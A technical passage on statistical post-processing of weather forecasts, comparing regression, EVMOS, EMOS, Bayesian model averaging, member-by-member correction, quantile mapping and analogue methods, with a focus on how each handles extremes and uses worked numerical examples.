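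The rule also assumes that the weather model does not change. Plotting residuals by date helps to check this, because a model upgrade appears as a step. If the residuals are plotted against the forecast instead, values of +1 °C before the upgrade and −1 °C after it can look like ordinary scatter. The correction can also cause steps. US MOS switches between warm-season and cool-season equations on 1 April and 1 October, and Glahn notes that field forecasters recognise the sudden change in bias as a problem.

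Squared error penalizes large misses heavily, so one miss of 6 °C counts as much as 36 misses of 1 °C. The forecast that minimizes it on average is the mean of the possible outcomes. If the residuals are skewed, with many slightly below zero and a few far above, that mean describes neither the usual outcome nor the dangerous one. A plot of the residuals shows the skew, but not whether squared error suits the user. For a warning, the probability of crossing a threshold is often more useful, and logistic regression estimates it directly.

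### Keeping the natural variability

Even when every assumption holds, least squares produces corrected forecasts whose variance is only *r*² times that of the observations, where *r* is the correlation between the raw forecasts and the observations. As lead time grows and *r* falls towards zero, the corrected forecast approaches the long-term average.

Vannitsem (2009), in *A unified linear Model Output Statistics scheme for both deterministic and ensemble forecasts*, attributes the flattening of forecasts by ordinary regression to the assumption that only the observations contain errors. His alternative, error-in-variables MOS (EVMOS), allows for errors in the predictors as well. It minimises the mean squared error divided by the sum of the variances of the observations and the corrected forecasts. Flattening the forecasts shrinks this divisor, which offsets the reduction in squared error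 that favours flattening in ordinary regression. With one predictor and a positive correlation, the slope is the standard deviation of the observations divided by that of the raw forecasts, whatever the strength of the correlation. The corrected forecasts therefore have the same variance as the observations over the training period.

EVMOS, however, has a larger mean squared error than ordinary regression. If *s*² is the variance of the observations, the error is *s*²(1 − *r*²) for ordinary regression and 2*s*²(1 − *r*) for EVMOS, a difference of *s*²(1 − *r*)². The table shows both methods applied to the means and spreads of the worked example at different correlations.

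| Correlation | Error, ordinary regression (in units of *s*²) | Error, EVMOS (in units of *s*²) | 38 °C becomes, ordinary regression | 38 °C becomes, EVMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 33.5 °C | 33.7 °C |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 30.7 °C | 33.7 °C |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 26.3 °C | 33.7 °C |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.60 | 21.9 °C | 33.7 °C |

When the correlation between forecasts and observations is high, EVMOS has only slightly larger squared error than least-squares regression. Below a correlation of 0.5, its squared error is larger than that of forecasting the long-term average every day. EVMOS can also do worse than removing the mean error alone if the model varies less than the weather. For example, with a forecast spread 0.8 times the observed one and a correlation of 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.84*s*² after removing the mean error and 1.00*s*² after EVMOS, where *s*² is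 the observed variance. EVMOS adds no information about which days will be extreme. It forecasts hot days about as often as they occur, but when the correlation is low, many of them fall on the wrong dates.

The case for EVMOS is stronger with ensembles. If forecasters apply ordinary regression to each member, the members converge on the average at long lead times, and their spread no longer indicates the uncertainty. Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem (2011), in *Post-processing through linear regression*, compared seven regression schemes in a three-variable model of convection and preferred those that keep the variability at long lead times. At intermediate lead times, none of the seven improved on the raw forecast.

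Matching the variability over a season doesn't guarantee a realistic ensemble spread on a given day. *Ensemble forecast post-processing over Belgium* reports that EVMOS mainly corrected the systematic error and added little to the ensemble's variance, so observations could still fall outside the range of the corrected members. EMOS, which adjusts the spread as well as the centre, produced an ensemble that encompassed the observations.

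## Correcting a whole probability distribution

Forecasters need a probability distribution to work out the chance of passing 38 °C, because a single corrected temperature, such as 34.8 °C, does not provide it. The raw ensemble gives only a rough distribution. An ensemble of fifty members can give a probability of 0% or 2% but nothing in between, and its members usually lie too close together. EMOS replaces the members with one smooth curve, Bayesian model averaging puts a curve around each member, and member-by-member correction moves each member.

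### EMOS: one curve for the whole ensemble

In its simplest form, EMOS forecasts a normal distribution with

mean = *a* + *b* × ensemble mean

variance = *c* + *d* × ensemble variance

The equation for the mean is a linear regression with the ensemble mean as its predictor. In the equation for the variance, *c* is the uncertainty that remains when all the members agree, and *d* controls how much the forecast widens when they disagree. Ordinary regression has no *d*, so it gives every day the same error margin.

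Suppose the ensemble mean is 34 °C, the ensemble variance is 1, and past forecasts have given *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0.98, *c* = 1.2 and *d* = 1.5. Then

mean = 1.5 + 0.98 × 34 = 34.82 °C

variance = 1.2 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.7, so the standard deviation is 1.64 °C

A temperature of 38 °C is 1.94 standard deviations above this mean, and the chance of exceeding it is about 2.6%. In a normal distribution with the raw mean and variance, 38 °C is four standard deviations above the mean, and the chance is about 0.003%. The extra spread matters more here than the shift, since widening the distribution alone would raise the chance to 0.75%, while shifting the mean alone would raise it to 0.07%. With a larger ensemble variance of 4, EMOS would give a chance of 12%.

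Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, tested the method on two-day forecasts from a five-member ensemble for the Pacific Northwest. If the five members were realistic, two-thirds of observations would fall within their range, but only 29% of temperature observations did. EMOS intervals designed to contain two-thirds of the temperature observations contained 68.6%, and the average CRPS fell from 2.07 to 1.61 °C. EMOS can also narrow a forecast. For sea-level pressure, its interval was narrower than the raw ensemble range in 28% of cases.

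The five members started from different centres' analyses, so Gneiting and colleagues gave each its own coefficient instead of using a single *b* for all of them. Some members were nearly duplicates, and the fit often gave one of them a negative coefficient. A version that ruled out negative coefficients was equally accurate and easier to interpret. If the members are interchangeable, as the perturbed members of ECMWF's ensemble are, a single coefficient for their mean is enough.

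The training data may also show only a weak relationship between ensemble variance and forecast error, which makes *d* small. Over the whole half-year, the correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error of the pressure forecasts was 0.33, but in one 40-day training window it was only 0.11, and the fitted *d* was practically zero. EMOS then forecasts practically the same spread every day. If some members predict dangerous heat, they can raise the forecast mean a little, but they don't widen the spread.

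### Two ways to fit the coefficients

Least squares has a formula for its coefficients. EMOS does not, so a computer searches for the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that give the best average score on the training data. Gneiting and colleagues minimised the CRPS, which for a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* is

CRPS = *σ* { *z* [2Φ(*z*) − 1] + 2φ(*z*) − 1/√π }, with *z* = (*y* − *μ*)/*σ*

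Here *y* is the observation, Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of its bell curve at *z*. If the temperature in the example reaches 38 °C, the EMOS forecast scores 2.29 °C and the raw normal distribution scores 3.44 °C. If it reaches only 34 °C, EMOS scores 0.54 °C and the raw distribution 0.23 °C. The search adjusts the coefficients to minimize the total score over all such days. It can stop at a local optimum, so sensible starting values help.

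The older alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the past observations most probable. For a normal distribution, this means minimising the average of

ln *σ* + *z*²/2

Maximum likelihood is more sensitive to large misses than CRPS fitting is. A miss of four standard deviations adds four times as much to the likelihood penalty as a miss of two, but its CRPS is only about 2.4 times as large. A few bad misses can therefore push the likelihood fit towards a larger spread. In the Pacific Northwest test, the temperature intervals from maximum likelihood averaged 5.92 °C wide and contained 72.7% of the observations, against a target of 66.7%. Those from the CRPS fit averaged 5.43 °C and contained 68.6%.

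The average CRPS of the two fits differed by less than 1%, but the choice between them matters more for extremes. If the standard deviation in the worked example grew in the same proportion, from 1.64 to 1.79 °C, the chance of exceeding 38 °C would rise from 2.6% to 3.8%.

Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, trace such differences between likelihood and CRPS fits to the shape of the distribution. They compared the two at 11 stations in central Europe, using ECMWF forecasts from 2011 to 2016. At an Alpine station one day ahead, the likelihood fit was too wide. The CRPS fit was better near the centre, but too many observations fell in its tails. When they replaced the normal distribution with Student's *t*, whose extra parameter can make the tails heavier, the two fits became almost identical and calibration improved a great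 deal.

Their simulations support this explanation. The artificial observations came from a logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than the normal. The two fits gave different spreads with a normal distribution, but both recovered the true coefficients with a logistic one, and maximum likelihood was then slightly more precise. Running both fits is therefore worthwhile, because a clear gap between them suggests that the distribution has the wrong tails. However, the heaviest tail isn't always the best. For forecasts 18 hours ahead, Student's *t* put too much probability in the tails, and the logistic distribution was nearly perfect.

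### Bayesian model averaging: one curve per member

A normal distribution has a single peak, so EMOS in this form can't represent a day with two distinct likely outcomes. Bayesian model averaging can. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, assume that one member is the best but that nobody knows in advance which one. They correct each member by linear regression, put a normal distribution around it and take the weighted sum:

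*p*(*y*) = *w*₁*g*₁(*y*) + … + *w*ₖ*g*ₖ(*y*)

Each *g* is a normal distribution centred on one corrected member, and all have the same standard deviation *σ*. Each weight *w* is the estimated probability that its member is the best, and the weights add up to 1.

The computer finds the weights and *σ* by repeating two steps until the values stop changing. First, it estimates how likely each member was to be the best in each past case. For example, if two members have equal weights, *σ* is 2 °C and their errors are 1 and 3 °C, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. Then it sets each member's weight to its average probability over all cases, and recalculates *σ* from the errors, counting each error in proportion to its probability. After these steps, Raftery and colleagues adjust *σ* to minimise the CRPS.

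One example is a temperature forecast for Packwood, Washington, on 14 June 2000. After correction, two members were near 12 °C and the other three were between 17.6 and 19.3 °C. The colder two had a combined weight of 46% and the warmer three 54%, so the distribution had two peaks, with a dip near its mean of about 15 °C. An EMOS curve with the same mean would have peaked in the dip. The observed temperature, about 19.5 °C, was above every member but inside the 90% interval.

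A member's weight depends on its accuracy and on what it adds to the other members. One of the five members had the third-smallest error but a weight of only 0.03, because its forecasts were almost the same as those of two more accurate members. Interchangeable members get equal weights, 1/50 each in an ensemble of 50.

The variance of the mixture is the variance between the corrected members plus *σ*². The forecast therefore widens when the members disagree and keeps some width even when they agree. But the method has no direct counterpart to *d*, so it is less able to narrow an ensemble that spreads too much. In a simulation with four times the correct ensemble variance, intervals meant to contain 66.7% of the observations contained 72%. Most real ensembles spread too little. For temperature in the Pacific Northwest, Bayesian model averaging had an average CRPS of 1.62 °C, close to the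 1.61 °C of EMOS for the same ensemble and period.

### Correcting each member

Member-by-member correction produces a corrected ensemble instead of a curve:

corrected member = *a* + *b* × ensemble mean + *g* × (member − ensemble mean)

The coefficients *a* and *b* correct the ensemble's centre, and *g* stretches or shrinks each member's distance from it. The ensemble keeps its shape, including any lopsidedness.

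This can greatly change the forecast probability of an extreme. Suppose 45 of 50 members forecast 33.67 °C and the other five forecast 37 °C. The ensemble mean is 34 °C and the variance is 1, as in the worked example, so EMOS again gives a 2.6% chance of exceeding 38 °C. With the same corrected mean and variance, Bayesian model averaging gives 4.6%, mostly because of the five hot members, and member-by-member correction gives 10%, because it moves those five to about 39.7 °C. Which probability is best depends on how often a hot minority has been right in the past, which can't be determined from an archive with few extremes.

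Keeping the members also helps with events that involve several places. If two valleys each have a 10% chance of heavy rain, the chance of heavy rain in both could be anything from 0 to 10%, and separate EMOS curves for the two valleys don't determine which. With corrected members, a forecaster can estimate that chance by counting how many have heavy rain in both. Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem (2014), in *Ensemble post-processing using member-by-member approaches*, point out that the correction preserves the members' rank correlations across places, times and variables. As long as *g* is positive, the wettest member stays the wettest. But if the raw members all put the storm in the wrong valley, so do the corrected ones.

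Ensemble copula coupling can give EMOS forecasts the same pattern. Forecasters draw as many values from each EMOS curve as there are ensemble members, then arrange them in the same rank order as the raw members.

In simplified chaotic systems, Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem found that correcting the spread helped only if they imposed two conditions. The corrected members had to vary as much over time as the observations, and the ensemble variance had to match the squared error of the ensemble mean. The method then did at least as well as EMOS, and correcting the spread improved the CRPS much more than correcting the mean.

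A fixed *g* can leave the spread too small when the members nearly agree. If their standard deviation is 0.2 °C, multiplying it by 1.64 gives only 0.33 °C, while EMOS with the coefficients above gives 1.12 °C. Oghbaei and Arsenault (2026), in *A Novel Member-By-Member Postprocessing Framework for Ensemble Temperature Forecasts*, describe a version where *g* is a constant plus a second constant divided by the ensemble spread. The second constant adds the same amount to the spread every day, so it has much the same effect as *c* in EMOS.

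Belgium's weather service has used member-by-member correction for ECMWF forecasts at 11 stations since the summer of 2020. Demaeyer, Vannitsem and Van Schaeybroeck (2021) report in *Statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts at the Belgian met service* that each fit uses about 200 reforecasts, from two start dates a week over five weeks in each of the past 20 years. From June to September 2020, the correction improved the CRPS for gusts at all lead times and for temperature during the first half of the forecast period. Almost all of the gain came from better calibration, and the forecasts became hardly any better at distinguishing one day from another.

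At Elsenborn, a station in the hilly Ardennes, one of the corrected gust forecasts was lower and less extreme than the raw ensemble. This reduction may well be right on average for a station where the model's gusts are too strong. But the 200 forecasts used for the fit contain few severe gales, so they provide little evidence that a gale needs the same reduction.

A small training ensemble also distorts the fit, as Roberts (2026) shows in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*. Every corrected member depends on the ensemble mean, which is noisy with only ten members. ECMWF's reforecasts had 10 members at the time, while its daily forecasts had about 50. For an ensemble that is already reliable, with half of the weather's variance predictable, *b* and *g* should both be 1. With ten members, Roberts's formulas give *b* = 0.91 and *g* = 1.00 when the fit minimises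 the ordinary CRPS, so the corrected members vary too little from day to day.

The adjusted CRPS is intended to remove the effect of ensemble size. Here it gives a worse result, with the same *b* but a *g* of 1.23, which spreads the members too widely. With 50 members, *g* would be 1.04. Fitting the coefficients with suitable reliability conditions instead of a score avoids the problem if there are enough past cases.

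### Choosing a distribution for each variable

The normal distribution is a reasonable starting point for temperature and pressure, whose errors are roughly symmetric. Wind speed can't be negative, and rainfall is often exactly zero, so both need other distributions.

One solution is to cut the distribution off at zero. A normal distribution with a mean of 2 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s has 16% of its probability below zero. Truncation removes that part and scales up the rest, which raises the mean to 2.6 m/s and the chance of exceeding 6 m/s from 2.3% to 2.7%. Censoring instead moves the 16% to exactly zero. Scheuerer and Möller (2015), in *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting on a grid based on ensemble model output statistics*, prefer truncation for wind because they consider that speeds can be very low but are never exactly zero. For rain, the probability at zero is useful because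 it is the chance of a dry day.

The truncated normal is still regularly used for wind. Its CRPS also has a closed form, so the fit works as before. Baran and Lakatos (2025), in *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts*, applied it at 8,726 stations to two ECMWF ensembles, with grids of 9 km and 36 km, and to combinations of them. Each ensemble had its own coefficient in the equation for the centre. EMOS improved all the forecasts and removed much of the difference between the ensembles.

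For the strongest wind of the day, forecasters can use the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which statisticians developed for the largest of many values. *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (Lerch and Thorarinsdottir, 2013) compared it with the truncated normal for daily maximum wind in Germany. Both gave calibrated forecasts. The best forecasts in the upper tail came from a combination that used the truncated normal when the ensemble median was low and the GEV when it was high.

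Rain needs a skewed distribution that also gives a probability to exactly zero. A common choice is the censored shifted gamma distribution. The gamma starts at zero and has a long right tail. Forecasters shift it left, then count everything below zero as dry. *Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, a package for the statistical software R, offers this distribution, a censored generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution for rain, and the log-normal for wind. Bayesian model averaging can also use other distributions around its members, and *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Bayesian Model Averaging*, by Sloughter, Raftery and colleagues, extended it to rain.

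The choice of distribution also determines the forecast for values higher than any in the training data. The coefficients are fitted mostly to ordinary days, and beyond the highest observation the distribution's formula alone determines how fast the probability falls.

| Distribution or method | Typical use | Assumption about values above the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Temperature, pressure | Probability falls faster and faster but never reaches zero |
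| Logistic | Temperature with more large misses | Probability falls by about the same factor with each further degree |
| Student's *t* | Temperature with more large misses | Probability falls more slowly still, at a rate the fit estimates |
| Truncated normal | Wind | As for the normal |
| Log-normal | Wind | Probability falls more slowly than for the logistic |
| GEV | Daily maximum wind | A shape parameter sets either a firm upper limit or a tail without one |
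| Censored shifted gamma | Rain | Probability falls by about the same factor with each further millimetre |
| Bayesian model averaging | Depends on the distribution around each member | The tail is that of the curves around the members |
| Member-by-member correction | Temperature, gusts | Probability is zero above the highest corrected member |

Forecasters can influence the tail by choosing another distribution or giving extremes more weight in the fit, but they still have to extrapolate.

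The GEV has an upper limit only if its shape parameter *ξ* is negative. That limit is *μ* − *σ*/*ξ*, where *μ* is the location and *σ* the scale. With *μ* = 15 m/s, *σ* = 3 m/s and *ξ* = −0.2, the limit is 30 m/s, so the forecast gives a gust of 31 m/s zero probability. Maximum likelihood estimation cannot select coefficients that make a gust in the training data impossible. Minimising the CRPS can, because the penalty for such a gust is finite and a good enough fit on other days can outweigh it.

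## Correcting by quantile mapping and by past analogues

EMOS and Bayesian model averaging need a formula for the shape of the forecast distribution, while two older methods take the shape from an archive of past forecasts and observations. Quantile mapping replaces a forecast with the observed value that is equally unusual for the place and season. Analogue methods find similar past forecasts and use the weather that followed them.

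### Replacing a forecast with the observation of equal rank

Quantile mapping compares two climatologies, one made up of all past forecasts for a place and season and the other of all past observations. It finds the share of past forecasts at or below today's value, then takes the observed value with the same share of observations at or below it:

corrected = *F*ₒ⁻¹(*F*ₘ(*x*))

Here *x* is the forecast, *F*ₘ(*x*) is its rank in the model's climatology as a fraction between 0 and 1, and *F*ₒ⁻¹ converts that rank into an observed value. The table gives both climatologies for an invented station with two years of daily maximum winds.

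| Rank | Forecast (m/s) | Observed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 12 |
| 99% | 14 | 18 |
| Highest in two years | 18 | 24 |

A forecast of 12 m/s lies halfway between the 90% and 99% values, so its rank is about 94.5% and the corrected wind is 15 m/s. The same table lowers a forecast of 2 m/s by 1 m/s and raises one of 14 m/s by 4 m/s, which a constant shift could not do.

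Rain needs an extra step because all dry days share the same rank. If the forecasts are dry on 60% of days and the observations on only 50%, one dry forecast in six has to become light rain. In *Seasonal bias-correction of daily precipitation over France using a stitch model*, Ear, Di Bernardino and colleagues (2025) give each dry day a random value below the wet-day threshold, apply the mapping, and set whatever is still below the threshold back to zero. This produces the right number of wet days, but the added wet days fall on random dates.

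Quantile mapping is quick to fit and still common as a baseline. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) uses it, with 200 forecasts as training data, to correct a US thunderstorm model that produces too much heavy radar reflectivity. *Skillful Data-Driven Subseasonal Soil Moisture Forecasting* (2026) uses 208 ECMWF forecasts from two years and fits 20 quantile levels to each year separately, leaving only about five forecasts between adjacent levels. That may be enough to correct the middle of the distribution, but the correction at the top depends on very few cases.

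### The dates play no part

The formula does not depend on which forecast went with which observation. In the five temperature pairs used earlier to fit a regression, the highest forecast was 26 °C and the highest observation 24 °C, so quantile mapping turns 26 °C into 24 °C. If the observations had come in the opposite order, with the coldest day following the warmest forecast, the regression slope would change from 0.725 to −0.725, but quantile mapping would still turn 26 °C into 24 °C. If both climatologies are normal distributions, the mapping is the same straight line as EVMOS with one predictor and a positive correlation, so it also keeps the full variability however poor the forecasts are.

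Quantile mapping can make forecasts of heavy rain worse, as Hamill and Whitaker (2006) show in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts Based on Reforecast Analogs*. They used 25 years of reforecasts to map each member of a US ensemble to the observed rainfall climatology. In northern Mississippi in August, the model forecast light rain too often and totals above 16 mm too seldom. The mapping therefore lowered forecasts below about 5 mm to zero and raised a forecast of 30 mm to about 45 mm. But the heaviest rain did not fall on the days with the heaviest forecasts. When the model forecast more than about 17 mm, the rain that followed was on average lighter than forecast, so the mapping raised forecasts that on average needed lowering.

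Zhao, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *How Suitable Is Quantile Mapping for Postprocessing GCM Precipitation Forecasts?*, reached a similar conclusion about seasonal rainfall. Quantile mapping removed the bias very well but could not ensure a realistic ensemble spread. Where forecasts and observations had no significant positive correlation, the mapped forecasts tended to be worse than climatology.

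Even where the correlation is good, quantile mapping gives one value where there should be a range. *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025) gives the example of a 4 mm/h forecast that is corrected to 6 mm/h because 4 mm/h is as rare in the forecasts as 6 mm/h is in the observations, although many different amounts can follow such a forecast. Isotonic distributional regression estimates that range from matched pairs of forecasts and observations. Its main assumption is that a higher forecast never makes heavy rain less likely.

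### As one step in a larger system

Quantile mapping is easier to defend when something else corrects the spread afterwards. Hamill and Scheuerer (2018), in *Probabilistic Precipitation Forecast Postprocessing Using Quantile Mapping and Rank-Weighted Best-Member Dressing*, describe a system of this kind for US rainfall:

1. Estimate the two climatologies from the past 60 days, adding data from other places with similar rainfall and terrain.
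2. Map every ensemble member, using its forecasts at a block of 5 by 5 grid points to allow for rain in slightly the wrong place.
3. Sort the mapped values and weight them by rank, with generally larger weights for the outlying ones.
4. Put a distribution around each value, wider for heavier rain, and take the weighted sum.

The weights in the third step come from counting how often the observed amount was closest to the lowest member, the second lowest and so on. This count uses the pairing of each forecast with its observation, which the mapping ignores. In a test from April to June 2016, the resulting probabilities were generally reliable and skilful.

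Training the mapping on 60 days of data caused errors when the seasons changed. Hamill, Stovern and Smith (2023), in *Improving National Blend of Models Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Using Long Time Series*, found that at Ithaca, New York, the mapping should reduce a 10 mm forecast to about 5 mm in August but about 8 mm in October, so an October correction trained on August data removes too much rain. They instead trained it on reforecasts from 2002 to 2019, using only the three months around the date. NOAA's *GEFSv12 Quantile Mapping Data & Documentation* describes a real-time product that applies the stored corrections to one model run each day.

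Stovern, Hamill and Smith (2023) tested the new version in the second part of the same study. They used the Brier skill score, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the climatological frequency. For one-day-ahead forecasts of the chance of any rain in the eastern US in the warm season, the score rose from about 0.1 to about 0.37, and the mapping produced nearly all of the gain. The forecast probabilities of more than 25 mm in six hours were too high both before and after correction, at all lead times and in both seasons. Stovern and colleagues suspect the cause is the weighting step, which had too few cases to treat the heaviest rain separately.

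Two of their cases show how much the method's performance depends on the kind of storm. In February 2019, moist Pacific air brought more than 75 mm of rain in six hours to the San Gabriel mountains in California. The mapped forecast showed a chance of heavy rain there even five days ahead, because mountains repeatedly force rain in the same places and the observed climatology contains that pattern. In July 2019, a cluster of thunderstorms dropped 75 mm in six hours on parts of Missouri and Iowa. The raw ensemble had given around an 80% chance of some rain near the western side of the cluster, but post-processing cut this to around 10%, probably because the block of 25 grid points included nearby points with dry forecasts.

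### Beyond the largest training value

The table for the invented station ends at a forecast of 18 m/s. If the model forecasts 22 m/s, that value has no rank in the archive, so the forecaster has to choose a rule for extending the mapping.

| Rule | Calculation | Corrected wind |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Highest observed value | 24 m/s |
| Constant offset | 22 + 6, the correction at the highest training forecast | 28 m/s |
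| Linear extension | 24 + 1.5 × 4, with the slope of the last two rows | 30 m/s |
| Fitted tail, shape 0.1 | 18 + 14.8 | 33 m/s |
| Fitted tail, shape −0.1 | 18 + 9.9 | 28 m/s |

The fitted tails need a few more lines of arithmetic. Suppose that forecasts above 14 m/s exceed it by 2 m/s on average and follow an exponential distribution. The chance that such a forecast also exceeds 22 m/s is then e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. For observations above 18 m/s, the forecaster fits a generalised Pareto distribution, which statisticians use for the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold. With a scale of 3 m/s and a shape of *ξ*, the excess with the same 1.8% chance is

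(3/*ξ*) × (0.018⁻*ᵠ* − 1), where *φ* = *ξ*

A shape parameter of 0.1 gives a heavy tail with no upper limit, while −0.1 gives a tail that ends at 48 m/s. The two tails map the highest training forecast, 18 m/s, to 24.6 and 23.4 m/s, on either side of the observed 24 m/s. Two years of data are therefore too few to determine which tail is right, but the corrected values for a forecast of 22 m/s differ by about 5 m/s.

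Hamill and colleagues chose the constant offset and applied it above the 99th percentile of wet forecasts, where the cumulative curves are so flat that a small error in their slope can greatly change the mapped amount.

The cap did better in *Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG* (Sagna, Lguensat and Diatta, 2026), which mapped rainfall from a reanalysis, a model-based reconstruction of past weather, to satellite estimates over West Africa. On two validation seasons, setting values beyond the training range to the largest observed value worked better than multiplying them by a constant ratio or fitting a Gumbel tail, which belongs to the GEV family. A cap limits the damage from very high values that are false alarms, which may be common for tropical storms because the reanalysis often misplaces them. But it also prevents any corrected value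 from exceeding the old record.

To avoid that limit, Ear and colleagues keep the observed ranks for ordinary rain and join a fitted tail to them, using a statistical test to choose the joining point. Trained on 25 years of French reanalysis data and tested on the next 11, their method did at least as well as every alternative, including mapping with the observed ranks alone. However, some places had only about 100 wet summer days in the 25 years, and the method has to fit a tail to the few heaviest of those.

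### When the climate warms

A fixed climatology becomes out of date as the climate warms. Suppose that forecast summer maximum temperatures used to average 26 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, so that their 99th percentile was 35.3 °C. If summers warm by 2 °C and the model reproduces this correctly, forecasts will exceed 35.3 °C on 3.4% of days instead of 1%. More forecasts will also fall beyond the training range, where the corrected value depends on the rule used to extend the mapping.

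The mapping can distort the warming too. Because the observed spread is three-quarters of the forecast spread, the mapping shrinks each degree of difference between forecasts to 0.75 °C. This correctly reduces the model's exaggerated day-to-day variations, but it also shrinks the 2 °C of warming to 1.5 °C, so the corrected forecasts are 0.5 °C too cold on average. Maurer and Pierce (2014), in *Bias correction can modify climate model simulated precipitation changes*, report that quantile mapping can similarly alter the simulated change in mean rainfall between two periods.

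Quantile delta mapping, which Cannon and colleagues introduced in 2015, keeps the model's change separate from the bias correction. It finds a value's rank in the model's new climatology, takes the old observed value at that rank, and adds the change in the model's value at that rank. In the example, the new 99th percentile of the forecasts is 37.3 °C, which is 2 °C higher than the old one. Adding 2 °C to the old observed 99th percentile of 33.0 °C gives a corrected value of 35.0 °C, compared with 34.5 °C from ordinary quantile mapping. *Physics-constrained generative machine learning-based high-resolution downscaling of Greenland's surface mass balance* (2025) uses quantile delta mapping to correct climate model output.

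A climate projection supplies decades of data for the new climatology, but a weather forecaster may have only a few recent summers, which are too few to estimate how the highest quantiles have changed. Adding the average warming to the whole distribution gives a more stable estimate, but it assumes that the hottest days have warmed as much as the rest.

### Looking up similar forecasts

Analogue methods do use the dates. With an endless archive and a stable climate, a forecaster could collect all the past forecasts identical to today's, and the weather that followed them would give the correct probabilities. For the whole globe, no archive will ever contain a close match. Hamill and Whitaker therefore matched only the rain forecast in one region at a time:

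1. Take the ensemble-mean rainfall forecast at 16 grid points about 250 km apart.
2. Compare it with the reforecasts for dates within 45 days of the same date in the other 24 years, about 2,180 candidates.
3. Keep the 10 to 75 dates with the smallest root-mean-square difference.
4. Look up the rain observed on those dates, on a 32 km grid, and count how often it exceeded the threshold.

If 15 of 50 dates had more than 25 mm, the probability is 30%. When the forecasts contain no useful information, the chosen dates are effectively random and the result is the climatological frequency, so the method avoids the Mississippi error. The table gives some Brier skill scores for the contiguous US.

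| Method | Over 2.5 mm, day 1 | Over 25 mm, day 1 | Over 25 mm, day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Quantile mapping of each member | 0.26 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Analogues | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Logistic regression | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Quantile mapping improved the forecasts of light rain but made those of heavy rain worse on both days. Analogues and logistic regression, which both learn from matched pairs, were far better and almost equal. Analogues are more convenient because one set of dates gives the probability for any threshold, while logistic regression needs a new fit for each.

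Matching more variables does not necessarily help. When Hamill and Whitaker added temperature and wind to the comparison, the day 1 score for 25 mm fell from 0.18 to 0.17, because the chosen dates then matched the rain forecast less closely.

### Why a record has no close analogue

If a forecast is so high that it occurs on only 1 day in 1,000, about two of 2,180 candidates will be as high. A forecaster who keeps 25 analogues must fill the other 23 places with milder cases. For a record forecast, every analogue is milder. Suppose the model forecasts 80 mm and the five highest forecasts in the archive are 62, 55, 50, 47 and 46 mm. These five closest analogues average 52 mm, so the method estimates what follows a forecast of about 52 mm. It also gives zero probability to any amount above the highest observed on those five dates. Keeping fewer analogues leaves out more of the milder cases, but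 with only five, the probability can change only in steps of 20 percentage points.

Analogues also tend to be too light for less extreme forecasts, though the bias is smaller. Light rain is more common than heavy rain, so the nearest matches to a forecast are more often slightly below it than above it. Hamill and Whitaker found that this made the probabilities too low, especially at short lead times. Matching forecasts by rank instead of by amount balanced the matches above and below the forecast and made the probabilities more reliable, although skill at 25 mm fell slightly. Matching by rank cannot help with a record forecast, because no past forecast is higher. At 25 mm, the analogue methods gave too little probability to the most likely events, while logistic regression, which extends a fitted curve, gave them too much.

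Forecasters also use analogues to restore realistic patterns between places after correcting each place separately. *COBASE* (Flos, François and colleagues, 2025) describes Sim Schaake, which works like ensemble copula coupling but takes the rank order from the weather observed on past days with similar ensemble forecasts. EMOS still sets the size of the extreme at each place, so the milder analogues do not weaken it. But the analogues determine which places have their extremes together, and a record storm may bring extremes to a combination of places not seen on any past day.

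## Why weak signals lead to under-correction and over-correction

Regression pulls forecasts of extremes towards the average, while quantile mapping keeps them extreme but often puts them on the wrong days. Both errors grow as the precursor signal weakens. In the simplest case, the correlation between raw forecasts and observations measures the signal's strength. The two methods nearly agree when this correlation is high, but when it is low, regression hardly ever forecasts an extreme, and most of the extremes that quantile mapping forecasts do not happen.

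### How much of an extreme the correction keeps

The arithmetic is easiest in standard units, the number of standard deviations a value lies from the average. If summer maximum temperatures at a station average 26 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, then 38 °C is 3 units above average.

Suppose that the forecast *x* and the observation *y*, both in standard units, follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. The result then takes four steps:

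1. On days with a forecast of *x*, the observations average *rx* and scatter around it with a variance of 1 − *r*².
2. No other single value has a smaller mean squared error than this average, so the best correction multiplies each forecast by *r*.
3. The relation is symmetric. On days with an observation of *y*, the raw forecasts averaged *ry*.
4. The correction multiplied those forecasts by *r* as well, so on the same days the corrected forecasts averaged *r*²*y*.

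The correlation enters twice because raw forecasts already fall short on extreme days and the correction then shrinks them further. At *r* = 0.9, the corrected forecast for a 3-unit event averages 2.43 units, or 35.7 °C instead of 38 °C. At *r* = 0.5, it averages only 0.75 units, or 29 °C.

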